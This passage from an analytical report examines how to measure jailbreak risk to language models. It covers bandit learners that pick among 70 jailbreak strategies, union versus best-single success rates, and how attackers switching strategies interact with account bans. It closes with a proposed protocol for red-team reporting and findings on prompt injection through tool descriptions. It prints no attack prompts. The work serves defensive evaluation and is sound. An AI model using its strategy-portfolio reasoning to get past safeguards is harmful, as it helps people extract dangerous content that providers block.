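SATzilla learns from a complete table of results, which an attacker may not have. In the *multi-armed bandit* problem, the learner must gather results as it goes. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds and sees only the outcome of the machine just played. The gambler must divide plays between machines that have paid well so far and machines that might be better.

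*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treated 70 published jailbreak strategies as the machines. It tested six learning methods on 15 open models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. The requests came from seven existing sets, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and from new ones written with the help of language models. Each learner practised on 9,036 requests, with 1,239 others set aside for testing. Five of the learners saw the result of only one strategy per practice request, or about 9,000 results per model. A full outcome table would have needed more than 630,000. The sixth learner saw the results of all 70 strategies and served as a reference.

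Without any strategy, the test requests succeeded 44% of the time on average across the models. The strategy with the highest average over all 15 models raised this to 73%. With five tries per request, the learners reached averages as high as 97%.

The next table shows average success with one try in a variant of the experiment, where the learners practised on five subject areas and were tested on requests from a sixth. The averages were within about six points of those in the main experiment.

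| Learner | Uses the text of the request | Results seen per practice request | Success with one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority (reference) | No | 70 | 86.2% |
| Thompson sampling | No | 1 | 84.6% |
| EXP3 | No | 1 | 73.0% |
| LinUCB | Yes | 1 | 69.7% |
| SquareCB | Yes | 1 | 54.1% |
| LinearCB | Yes | 1 | 47.2% |

### Fitting the choice to the model

Shukla and colleagues describe their learners as outperforming the best jailbreaks, but the comparison is with strategies that do best on average over all the models. With $y^M_{is}$ for the result of strategy $s$ on request $i$ and model $M$, there are three levels of choice:

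$$\max_s\,\operatorname*{mean}_{M,\,i}\,y^M_{is}\ \le\ \operatorname*{mean}_{M}\,\max_s\,\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,y^M_{is}\ \le\ \operatorname*{mean}_{M,\,i}\,\max_s\,y^M_{is}.$$

On the left, the attacker uses one strategy for every model, which gives the 73%. In the middle, the attacker uses the best strategy for each model, which gives the average best single rate. The average union rate is on the right.

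With one try per request, a learner that ignores the request can't be expected to close any of the gap between the best single rate and the union rate. Once it has stopped learning, it picks each strategy $s$ with some fixed probability $\pi_s$. Its expected success rate on a model is then $\sum_s\pi_s\,\mathrm{ASR}(s)$, a weighted average of the separate rates, which can't exceed the highest of them. Its gain over the 73% comes entirely from fitting the choice of strategy to the model.

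Results on individual models support this. On GPT-OSS-20B, a strategy that was among the best on average succeeded only 6% of the time, while Thompson sampling found a better choice and reached 49%. Fang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on the 120-billion-parameter version. In another test, Shukla and colleagues removed the 60 strategies with the highest average success rates. Choosing at random among the remaining ten succeeded about 20% of the time, but the better learners still reached about 50%. They could do this because some strategies that are weak on average are strong on a particular model.

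On Llama-3.1-8B, the reference learner and Thompson sampling ended up with almost the same success rate as the best single strategy for that model. The 86% in the table is therefore probably close to the average success rate of each model's best single strategy.

### Whether features of the request help

The three learners that used the text of the request could in principle have exceeded the best single rate, but all three did worse than the learners that ignored the text. Shukla and colleagues don't know why, but suspect an interaction between the features and the prediction method.

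The experiment's design may explain this result. The features were embeddings of the whole prompt after the strategy had reworded the request, compressed to between 10 and 32 numbers, so a request inside a long template could easily have had little effect on them. From the same results, these learners also had to estimate how each strategy's success varied with the features, as well as how often it succeeded. With about 9,000 practice requests and 70 strategies, each strategy got about 130 tries on average. LinUCB and LinearCB had probably not finished learning before the test, because their success rates rose by 6 and 5 points when they went on learning during it. The experiment is good evidence that a simple use of embeddings doesn't help, but it only weakly suggests that requests contain no useful information.

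Another experiment with text features looks much more favourable at first. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to choose combinations from about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics. A second language model turned each combination into an attack. Across 10,000 tries against Llama-3-70B, the network's choices succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 8.8% for random combinations.

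But the network chose the requests as well as the tactics, so it could raise its success rate by returning to requests that the model answers easily. The counts suggest that it did:

| Choice of combinations | Successes in 10,000 tries | Different requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 |
| Network, favouring variety | 1,552 | 1,321 |
| Network, favouring success | 4,500 | 1,052 |

The version that favoured success had five times as many successes as random choice, but it broke only 22% more requests. The version that favoured variety broke 53% more. Zymet and colleagues also found that the network narrowed its range of requests much more than its range of tactics. They suggest that developers have protected these models against certain classes of request but not classes of tactic. If so, the network mainly learned which requests are easy, and that doesn't help an attacker who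 wants an answer to one particular request.

In a further test, Zymet and colleagues fixed the request and let the network choose only the tactic. It succeeded on all 400 HarmBench requests against Mistral-7B and on 93.4% of them against Llama-3-70B, but it had up to 150 tries per request. With 150 independent tries, a 2% chance of success on each would give a 95% chance of at least one success, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the network matched tactics to requests.

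The network learned faster and succeeded more often when its features were embeddings from a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together than when they came from an ordinary language model. The choice of embeddings probably doesn't explain the poor results in the bandit experiment, because Shukla and colleagues compared five embedding models and kept the best one for each learner.

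A clean test would choose a strategy for each request with one try, score the choices on new requests, and compare them with the best single strategy for the same model. None of these experiments shows that choosing a strategy for each request closes any of the gap under these conditions.

### Several tries instead of a good guess

The results with five tries are better evidence of differences between requests. The models answered without randomness and the learners never repeated a strategy on a request, so each extra success came from a strategy that worked where the earlier ones had failed. Some learners gained up to 36 points from the four extra tries, but part of that gain only made up for a poor first choice. It is fairer to compare the 97% with the average best single rate of about 86%, which leaves a gap of 11 points. The gap could be nearer 5 points, since the 86% comes from the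 variant with separate subject areas.

Judge errors probably account for little of the 97%. The judge agreed with the reference labels on about 94% of a validation set, though another language model supplied some of those labels. If the judge independently mistook 5% of failed attempts for successes, it would mark 23% of unbroken requests as broken after five attempts. A true rate of 96% would then appear as 97%.

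An attacker can reach such rates without predicting anything about the individual request. In the running example, an attacker who tries A, C and D in the greedy order and stops at the first success needs 17 tries to break nine of the ten requests. The selector that closes half of the gap breaks seven with ten tries. The attacker also learns from failed tries. If A fails on a request, for example, B will certainly fail too. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) describes a system that chooses its next strategy based on how the answers to its earlier tries were judged.

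These rates are for open models, which anyone can query without limit. In a small trial on Grok, a commercial model, Shukla and colleagues used strategy choices learned on Llama-3.1-8B and succeeded 21% of the time. Good guesses would help most against a service like this, where the provider can limit the number of tries.

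## Which attacker the number should describe

The claim that the best single rate understates the risk from an attacker rests on four premises:

1. The attacker has several strategies.
2. The attacker can try them in turn, or predict which one will work.
3. The strategies succeed on different requests.
4. One success on a request is enough to matter.

If all four hold, the union rate is the better guide. But each premise is true of some attackers and false of others.

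### How many strategies an attacker has

Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum may have only one strategy, and it may no longer work. Timm and colleagues expect jailbreaks copied word for word to do poorly, because providers block exact prompts that circulate widely. Even the success rate of the best single strategy may overstate this attacker's chances, since the attacker may not have that strategy.

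However, the ideas behind public jailbreaks last longer than their wording. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online communities. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, anyone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. The first premise is therefore doubtful for a casual user but safe to assume for anyone willing to adapt what others have posted.

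### Bans and detection

An attacker who tries strategies in turn will fail often, and a provider that watches for those failures can ban the account before the attacker tries a second strategy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists detecting and banning malicious users among the safeguards companies may use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company also reviews past use for patterns of misuse.

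Suppose that each failed try leads to a ban with probability $d$ before the attacker can try again. The attacker uses the strategies in a fixed order, and $g_j$ is the share of requests that the $j$-th strategy is the first to break. To reach that strategy, the attacker has to survive $j-1$ failures, so the chance of breaking a randomly chosen request is

$$S(d)=\sum_j (1-d)^{\,j-1}g_j.$$

In the running example, with the order A, C, D, this is $0.5+0.3(1-d)+0.1(1-d)^2$. It equals 90% (the union rate) if the provider never bans anyone, 85% if $d$ is 10%, 67.5% if $d$ is 50%, and 50% (the best single rate) if every failure leads to a ban.

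Failures also add up over a longer project. An attacker who works through all ten requests in this order fails eight times, and with $d$ at 10% the account has a 43% chance of surviving. An attacker who uses only A fails five times, and the account has a 59% chance of surviving.

The objection applies most strongly to well-defended models that a company hosts. In Gray Swan's tracker, a single attempt at a chemical weapons request succeeds 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 49 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon for an even chance of success. A provider that notices a dozen suspicious failures would stop most such attackers.

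Account bans can't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. An attacker can also move to another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race in which the attacker may find a weak model before giving up or getting caught.

### Whether the strategies differ enough

Carlini and colleagues conceded that the worst single attack on an image classifier often comes close to the per-example result, and one finding from FAR.AI's tests suggests that jailbreaks might behave similarly. Timm and colleagues compared 500 attacks built by an experienced red-teamer with 1,000 random combinations of the same techniques. They measured success rates across ten pairings of a model (Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) with a risk area. The two sets tended to succeed most often on the same pairings, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues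 conclude that the expert improved attacks on known weak points but did not find different ones.

That correlation compares averages for whole areas, such as explosives or cyberattacks. Two jailbreaks can both do well on explosives overall and still fail on different requests. Timm and colleagues also found that some techniques helped across models and areas, while the effect of others varied. The gaps of 18 to 37 points on small open models remain the best direct evidence for the third premise. It is a reasonable guess that the premise also holds for the strongest current models, but nobody appears to have tested it.

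### Projects that need many answers

Someone building a weapon or breaking into a network usually needs answers to many questions, so the most valuable tool for them is a *universal jailbreak*, one strategy that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic contrasts this with a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and considers narrow jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity because they limit the attacker. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity includes breadth as one of four factors, partly because a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack.

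On this view the union rate measures the wrong thing, since it counts scattered successes that no attacker could put together. The running example gives a mixed verdict:

- A project that needs answers 1 to 4 requires only strategy A. The other strategies add nothing.
- A project that needs answers 4, 6 and 9 requires a portfolio. No single strategy succeeds on more than one of the three, but A, C and D together succeed on all of them.
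- A project that needs answer 10 fails either way.

In general, let $P$ be the set of requests a project needs. One strategy can complete the project if the left-hand expression equals 1, and a portfolio can if the right-hand one does:

$$\max_s\ \min_{i\in P}\ y_{is}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{i\in P}\ \max_s\ y_{is}.$$

The next table gives the share of all possible projects of each size that an attacker could complete in the running example.

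| Answers needed | With one strategy, chosen for the project | With all four strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 36% | 80% |
| 3 | 10% | 70% |
| 4 | 2% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 50% |

When no strategy is close to universal, needing many answers makes a choice of strategies more valuable to an attacker. The objection holds only if a universal jailbreak exists or if a single strategy can get all the answers a project needs. The second condition is quite plausible, because real projects are not random sets of requests. If requests 1 to 5 all concern fraud, for example, a fraudster needs only strategy A.

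Even a universal jailbreak can fail on some requests, depending on how "universal" is defined. If a project calls for ten answers, a jailbreak that just meets FAR.AI's 75% threshold has only a 6% chance of getting them all, assuming it succeeds or fails independently on each request. A second, independent jailbreak of the same strength would raise this to 52%. An attacker might also manage without a few of the answers. The UK AI Security Institute describes stronger universal jailbreaks, whose answers to forbidden requests are about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A portfolio can add very little to such a jailbreak, and an attacker who has one also fails less often and so attracts less attention.

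Anthropic's draft scale partly accounts for portfolios by letting assessors raise a jailbreak's rating if it links with other known jailbreaks and the combined risk is materially worse. Strategies A, C and D would meet this condition for the project that needs answers 4, 6 and 9.

### Successes of little practical use

A judge may count an answer as a successful jailbreak even if it helps nobody. People often disagree about whether such an answer should count. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

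In a case with much larger consequences, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12, 2026, after learning of their report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic then suspended both models for all users. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government approved this on June 26, and returned Fable 5 to general use on July 1. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter, but by its account the safeguards failed and the attacker gained almost nothing.

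Jailbreaks can also make answers worse, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it.

A stricter judge deals with much of this objection. Timm and colleagues count an answer only if it is relevant and actionable and contains enough of the harmful details on a checklist, though they don't check whether the details are correct. Stricter judging changes the entries in the outcome table but not how the tester calculates the two rates. The gap between the rates may shrink, however. If strategy C's answers in the running example were too garbled to use, the best single rate would stay at 50% while the union rate fell from 90% to 70%.

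### What evaluators publish

MLCommons publishes an average. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, present version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, which reports a *resilience gap*:

$$\text{resilience gap}=\text{safe rate on plain requests}-\text{safe rate under attack}.$$

The test applied every attack tactic once to each of 1,200 requests and weighted all tactics equally. Across 39 open-weight models, the safe rate (the share of answers that break no rules) fell from 79.89% to 60.07%.

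Goel and colleagues point out that weak tactics dilute strong ones when all are weighted equally. Suppose the model in the running example refuses all ten plain requests. Its resilience gap is then 37.5 points, the mean rate of the four strategies. Adding a fifth strategy that never works would lower the gap to 30 points, although an attacker could still succeed on nine of the ten requests. With all but one of the tactics, at least one model gave fewer unsafe answers than it did to the plain requests, and averaging lets these cases cancel out some of the successes.

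Goel and colleagues say that the score is not an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. They keep the result for every pair of request and tactic, so they could calculate a union rate, but it would have meant little because their judge marked 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe. If the judge's errors were independent, ten tactics would make 97% of unbroken requests look broken. The October 2026 version of the benchmark also reports averages.

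The UK AI Security Institute measures how many hours an expert red-teamer needs to find a universal jailbreak. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, for biological misuse. The expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the second. The finished attacks performed similarly, so success rates alone would have shown no progress.

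The time needed to find a jailbreak depends heavily on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The time also depends on the person, and a single lucky idea could cut it from seven hours to one. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

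By late 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Before Fable 5 launched in June, the institute, the US government and other outside testers spent thousands of hours testing it and Mythos 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's account in Quartz.

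Anthropic's public statements mostly concern the worst jailbreak anyone has found. Its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The company has also acknowledged that narrower jailbreaks work on every safeguard in the industry, and it expects that someone will eventually find universal ones too. A search for universal jailbreaks tests whether any single jailbreak's success rate exceeds some high threshold, but it doesn't measure how many requests the narrower jailbreaks cover between them.

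Two outside groups have tried to measure how vulnerable models remain to jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 requests, and three judges voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the remaining weakness was larger than it appears from aggregate figures. 0DIN, a bounty programme for jailbreaks, argues for counting how many known jailbreaks still work on a model, and counts eleven for Fable 5. Such a count can mislead in the same way as a list of success rates, because eleven versions of strategy A would break no more requests than one.

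FAR.AI's leaderboard directly compares OpenAI and Google models. Of its 1,000 random attacks, 18 were universal in at least one area against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none were universal in any area against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or the earlier GPT-5.5. From such counts, Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost $278 for Gemini and more than $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists for that model.

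The dollar figures apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools but doesn't know which techniques work. Against Gemini, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues consider particularly effective against the most robust models.

| Evaluator | Published figure | Kind of measure |
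|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Fall in safe answers under attack | Average over tactics |
| Gray Swan | Chance that a single attempt succeeds | Average over attempts |
| Timm and colleagues | Number of universal jailbreaks and cost of finding one | Threshold on single-strategy rates, plus cost |
| UK AI Security Institute | Time to find a universal jailbreak | Expert hours |
| Anthropic | Whether testers found a universal or critical jailbreak | Threshold on the worst jailbreak, sometimes with hours |
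| 0DIN | Known jailbreaks that still work | Count of strategies |

None of these figures is a union rate, and none shows how success grows with the number of tries.

### Matching the measure to the threat

An average is the right kind of measure for casual misuse. Casual misusers send a harmful request as it stands, or paste in a template they have seen, and give up after a try or two. The test should therefore allow one or two tries and weight each tactic by how often people use it. MLCommons weights its tactics equally, but Goel and colleagues recognise the problem and want future versions to represent the attacks people actually make.

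A persistent individual wants a particular answer and will switch strategies to get it. The relevant measure is the share of requests broken within a stated number of tries, with switching allowed. On an open-weight model, where nobody can cut the attempts short, this share approaches the union rate. On a hosted model, it depends on how quickly the provider reacts to failed attempts. The success rate of the best single strategy is a fair estimate only if the provider bans users after one failure.

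For a skilled team with a long project, testers should first measure how much expert time or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Success rates for published strategies are a poor guide because the team can invent its own. Even the union rate across published strategies is only a lower limit on what the team could achieve. If testers find a universal jailbreak that works on nearly everything, a union rate adds little information. If they find none, they still need to test whether several narrow jailbreaks could together supply every answer a realistic project requires.

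## A proposed set of portfolio measures for red-team reports

A developer deciding what to fix and a customer choosing between models need different numbers, but most of them can come from one outcome table. Maple and colleagues, in their study of attack configurations, ask researchers to publish the success rate of every configuration, the best and mean rates, the Variant Sensitivity Measure and Union Coverage. They expect this to take little extra work, because anyone who reports a best configuration has usually run the others already. The eight measures below extend this set to cover strategies of different kinds, limited tries and the effect of a defence.

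### The eight measures

A tester needs two separate sets of requests. The tester uses the *development requests* to choose the best single strategy $s^*$, the order $\pi$ in which to try the strategies, the strongest family $F^*$ and the selector's rule. The *test requests* are only for scoring. In the formulas, $n$ is the number of test requests, and $y_{is}$ is 1 if strategy $s$ has a confirmed success on test request $i$ and 0 otherwise.

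| Measure | Question | Data needed | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single rate | How far does one strategy get an attacker? | One strategy on every request | Standard |
| Confirmed union rate at a stated budget | How many requests can an attacker break by switching? | Each request tried until a confirmed success or the end of the budget | Attack bundling and Union Coverage, with a budget and confirmation added |
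| Success within $k$ tries | How quickly does switching work? | The same, in a fixed order | Adapted from solver schedules |
| Variety gain | Does switching beat repeating? | Also $k$ tries of the best strategy | New |
| Remaining union after a block | What would one fix leave? | Every strategy outside the blocked family | New |
| Shapley share by family | Which kinds of strategy account for the union? | Complete rows | Game theory |
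| Share of gap closed | Can an attacker guess the right strategy? | Features of each request and the selector's results | Algorithm selection |
| Estimated gain from one more strategy | How much might the test have missed? | Complete rows | Ecology |

The best single rate is

$$b=\frac1n\sum_i y_{is^*}.$$

Lindauer and colleagues also choose their single best solver on training problems. A developer can lower $b$ by blocking one well-known strategy, and a tester can lower it by running strong strategies with poor settings.

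For a budget of $T$ tries per request, let $P_T$ be the set of strategies the tester can afford. The confirmed union rate is

$$U_T=\frac1n\sum_i\max_{s\in P_T}y_{is}.$$

This rate falls if the testers leave out a strong strategy or use the budget on near-identical strategies, and it rises if they make attempts they don't report. The rate therefore means little unless the report also gives the budget and the list of strategies.

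Success within $k$ tries is

$$S_k=\frac1n\sum_i\max_{j\le k}y_{i\pi(j)}.$$

Choosing the order after seeing the test results will make the first few values of $S_k$ too high, and putting weak strategies first will make the model look safer than it is. The greedy order from the development requests avoids both problems.

The variety gain is $V_k=S_k-R_k$, where the first $k$ entries in the order are different strategies and $R_k$ is the share of requests broken by $k$ tries of one strategy. A tester can inflate the gain by repeating a weak strategy, or by switching off the model's randomness so that repetition achieves nothing. The repeated strategy should therefore be the one that did best with $k$ tries on the development requests, and the model should run with the settings its users get.

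The remaining union is

$$B=\frac1n\sum_i\max_{s\notin F^*}y_{is},$$

where $F^*$ is the family whose removal lowers the union most on the development requests. The result depends heavily on how the tester draws the families. With every strategy in one family, $B$ is zero. With every strategy in its own family, near-copies of the blocked strategy stay in the table and $B$ may be no lower than the full union. $B$ is also a forecast, because a real defence can change how well the other strategies work.

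For the Shapley share, let $y_{iF}$ be 1 if any member of family $F$ breaks request $i$, and let $c_i$ be the number of families that break it. The share, with $U$ for the union rate over all the strategies, is

$$\frac{1}{nU}\sum_{i:\,c_i>0}\frac{y_{iF}}{c_i}.$$

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) uses Shapley values to credit solvers for progress on satisfiability problems. If a red-team report credits jailbreak families the same way, splitting one family in two raises its combined share of the credit for any request that another family also breaks.

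A selector with success rate $r_g$ closes a share $(r_g-b)/(U-b)$ of the gap. The selector is realistic if it was trained only on development requests and uses only what an attacker would know before the first try. In other fields, good selectors have closed between 25% and 96% of the gap, according to the survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018).

The tester should calculate this share from the overall rates, not average it request by request. Suppose a selector in the running example always picks strategy C. Of the four requests where A fails and another strategy succeeds, C breaks three, so the average over those requests is 75%. But C fails on all five requests that A breaks, so the share calculated from the overall rates is (30 − 50)/(90 − 50), or −50%. In *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026), a study of route-planning solvers,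 the two calculations gave 76% and 48% for the same selector.

The estimated gain from one more strategy is

$$G=\min\Big(1-U,\ \frac{Q_1}{mn}\Big),$$

with $Q_1$ for the number of requests that exactly one of the $m$ strategies breaks. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same Good–Turing estimate as a measure of the risk that remains after testing a program. Near-copies lower $G$ and false successes raise it. The limit of $1-U$ matters when there are few strategies. Counting by family in the running example gives $Q_1/m=7/3$, or 2.3 new requests, when only one request remains unbroken.

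### The protocol

1. State the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for three things: what counts as a success, which requests the attacker might make, and the conditions, such as access to the model and the number of tries. Testers often skip even the first. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. The requests need checking too. In one published set, Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten "political activities" requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model answered it.

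2. Group the strategies into families before running them. Maple and colleagues at MLCommons offer a ready-made scheme with four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. Each attack goes under the one mechanism that does most of the work.

3. Split the requests, keeping rewordings of the same request together. The MLCommons team chose its attack settings on about 15 development prompts, which it then left out of the scoring. That keeps the sets separate, but 15 is very few. A strategy that succeeds half the time would have a margin of error of about 25 points, so the tester could easily pick the wrong settings or order. A third of the requests would be a safer share if the full set has several hundred.

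4. Fix the tries and costs. The plan should give the number of tries per strategy, the model's settings and the computing or money each strategy may use. Every prompt sent to the target should count as a try, including each message in a long conversation.

5. Record every outcome. Each try needs its own line, with codes for the request, strategy and configuration, the model's answer, the judge's verdict and the cost. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs lacked this detail. When a strategy produces an unusable prompt, the MLCommons team substitutes another attack from the same category. That is reasonable for an average over the category, but in an outcome table it would mix two strategies in one column, so the tester should mark the entry as missing or as a substitute.

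6. Confirm the successes. A person should read flagged answers for each request until one proves to be a real success or none are left. Disagreement between judges can show where to read first. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on 1,040 answers, and all eight agreed on 928 of them. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 answers that a person had labelled as successes.

7. Resample the requests to get uncertainty intervals. The tester draws $n$ rows from the outcome table at random, allowing repeats, recalculates every measure, and does this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Each row stays whole, because the overlap between strategies is what the measures depend on.

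8. Release the outcome table without the attack prompts. Codes can replace the names of requests and strategies, as they did for problems and algorithms in the 2017 contest that Lindauer and colleagues ran. Readers can still recalculate most of the measures if the table includes a family code for each strategy. The share of gap closed also needs the selector's choices, and the variety gain needs the repeated tries.

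Confirmation matters most when the tester compares models, because a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look more robust. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge makes different kinds of mistake on each model, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Wan and colleagues found a real case with two Llama models. The HarmBench judge gave success rates of 4.4% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer one, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A person who read the same answers found little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The tester should therefore check the judge's errors separately for each model and each family of strategies.

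Some confirmed successes rarely happen again. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often a weakness reappears in independent trials. The same figure would be useful next to the union rate, because the union rate counts an attack that works once in fifty runs the same as one that works every time.

Resampling also shows how stable a ranking is if the tester uses the same draws for every model and counts how often two models change places. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used resampling to test whether rewording the judge's instructions could reverse the order of two models. Reversals occurred mainly among models in the middle of the ranking, and the safest and least safe models almost never moved.

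Resampling fails when no strategy succeeds on any request, because every draw then gives zero. The tester needs a direct calculation instead. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if attacks succeed on 1% of requests, a tester who requires 299 independent requests without a success has a less than 5% chance of passing the model.

Even a coded table can help an attacker if the family names show which kind of strategy works on which model. The MLCommons team withholds such results for individual models, partly because it can't yet calculate reliable margins of error for them. Timm and colleagues publish a redacted report and offer the full version to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. A tester could likewise publish the table immediately with codes in place of family names, then add the names after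 the developer has had time to respond.

### A report card for the running example

In the running example, A succeeds on requests 1 to 5, B on 1 to 4, C on 6 to 8, and D on 5, 8 and 9. The card below assumes that repeated tries change nothing, so a strategy that fails once on a request always fails on it. It also assumes that:

- a person has confirmed every success;
- A and B form one family, and C and D are each their own;
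- the development requests identified A as the best strategy, A and B as the strongest family, and A, C, D, B as the order;
- requests 1 to 5 concern fraud and 6 to 10 weapons, and the selector learned to use A for fraud and C for weapons.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best single rate (A) | 50% | 20–80% |
| Confirmed union rate, four tries per request | 90% | 70–100% |
| Success within one try | 50% | 20–80% |
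| Success within two tries | 80% | 50–100% |
| Success within three tries | 90% | 70–100% |
| Variety gain, two tries | 30 points | 0–60 |
| Variety gain, four tries | 40 points | 10–70 |
| Remaining union after blocking A and B | 50% | 20–80% |
| Shapley share of A and B | 50% | 20–80% |
| Shapley shares of C and D | 28% and 22% | not calculated |
| Share of gap closed by the selector | 75% | 20–100% |
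| Estimated gain from one more strategy | 7.5 points | not meaningful |

The intervals are wide because ten requests are far too few for a real test. The estimated gain has no useful interval because the main uncertainty is what the next strategy will be, and resampling requests can't show that.

The assumption about repeated tries affects the variety gain most. If A instead had an independent 50% chance on every request at each try, four tries of A would break about 94% of requests. The variety gain at four tries would then be about −4 points, if the other results stayed the same.

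### Same best single rate, different risk

Suppose a tester tries three strategies (role play, encoding and long conversations) on three invented models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, using the same 100 requests. On Ash, encoding succeeds only where role play does, and long conversations succeed only where encoding does, so the strategies overlap as much as possible. On Birch, no two strategies succeed on the same request. On Cedar, encoding succeeds on five requests where role play fails, and long conversations succeed only where both of the other strategies do.

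| Model | Role play | Encoding | Long conversation | Best single rate | Union rate | Union after blocking role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 30% | 25% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Birch | 30% | 25% | 20% | 30% | 75% | 45% |
| Cedar | 40% | 20% | 15% | 40% | 45% | 20% |

Ash and Birch would look identical in an ordinary report. Ash's developer would gain little by blocking role play, because encoding still works on 25 of the same 30 requests. The developer would do better to find out what those requests have in common, perhaps a topic, and train the model to refuse them more firmly. Birch's developer would stop 30 requests by blocking role play, but 45 others would still get through. Each of the other strategies needs its own defence, unless a filter on the model's answers can stop all three.

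Whether Birch or Cedar looks safer depends on the measure. Birch looks safer by the best single rate (30% against Cedar's 40%), but Cedar looks safer by the union rate (45% against Birch's 75%). The ranking reverses at the second try, when an attacker who uses role play and then encoding has broken 55% of requests on Birch and 45% on Cedar.

A customer choosing between them should therefore ask what happens after a failed try. If each failure leads to a ban with probability $d$, the attacker's chances of breaking a randomly chosen request are

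$$0.30+0.25(1-d)+0.20(1-d)^2\quad\text{on Birch,}\qquad 0.40+0.05(1-d)\quad\text{on Cedar.}$$

The two are equal when $d$ is about 63%, and Cedar is safer below that. Cedar's developer also has an easier job, since blocking role play would more than halve the union rate.

One hundred requests are too few to be sure of this reversal. If the outcomes on the two models are unrelated, the difference in each measure has a margin of error of about 13 points. The 30-point difference in union rates is clear, but the 10-point difference in best single rates could be due to chance. The tester would need about 170 requests to distinguish that 10-point difference from zero.

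The guard tests by Zhang and colleagues may show a similar reversal. Adding GuardReasoner slightly raised the best single rate but lowered the union rate, though both differences could be due to chance.

Stronger evidence that rankings depend on the choice of attack comes from a related field, prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with identical instructions placed either in a tool's output or in its description. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two placements. Gemini 3 Flash followed the instructions 8.8% of the time when they were in the output and 74.6% when they were in the description, while GPT-4.1 followed them 54.9% and 6.8% of the time, respectively.

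Most benchmarks test only the tool's output. When Sakib and colleagues instead ranked models by the higher of their two success rates, the order of 15 pairs reversed. For the median model, the higher rate was only 1.4 points above the rate for tool output, so a few models account for most of the risk that testing only tool output misses. The higher rate is a best single rate, not a union rate, and the result doesn't show how often those two measures would rank models differently.

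### When the full table costs too much

Running 1,500 attack variants on 360 requests and four models would have produced more than two million outcomes. Timm and colleagues instead tested in stages. They ran a variant on 24 further requests per area of risk only if it passed the first stage, and on all 72 requests per area only if it passed again. This finds universal jailbreaks efficiently, but the later stages leave out the narrower jailbreaks that a union rate has to count.

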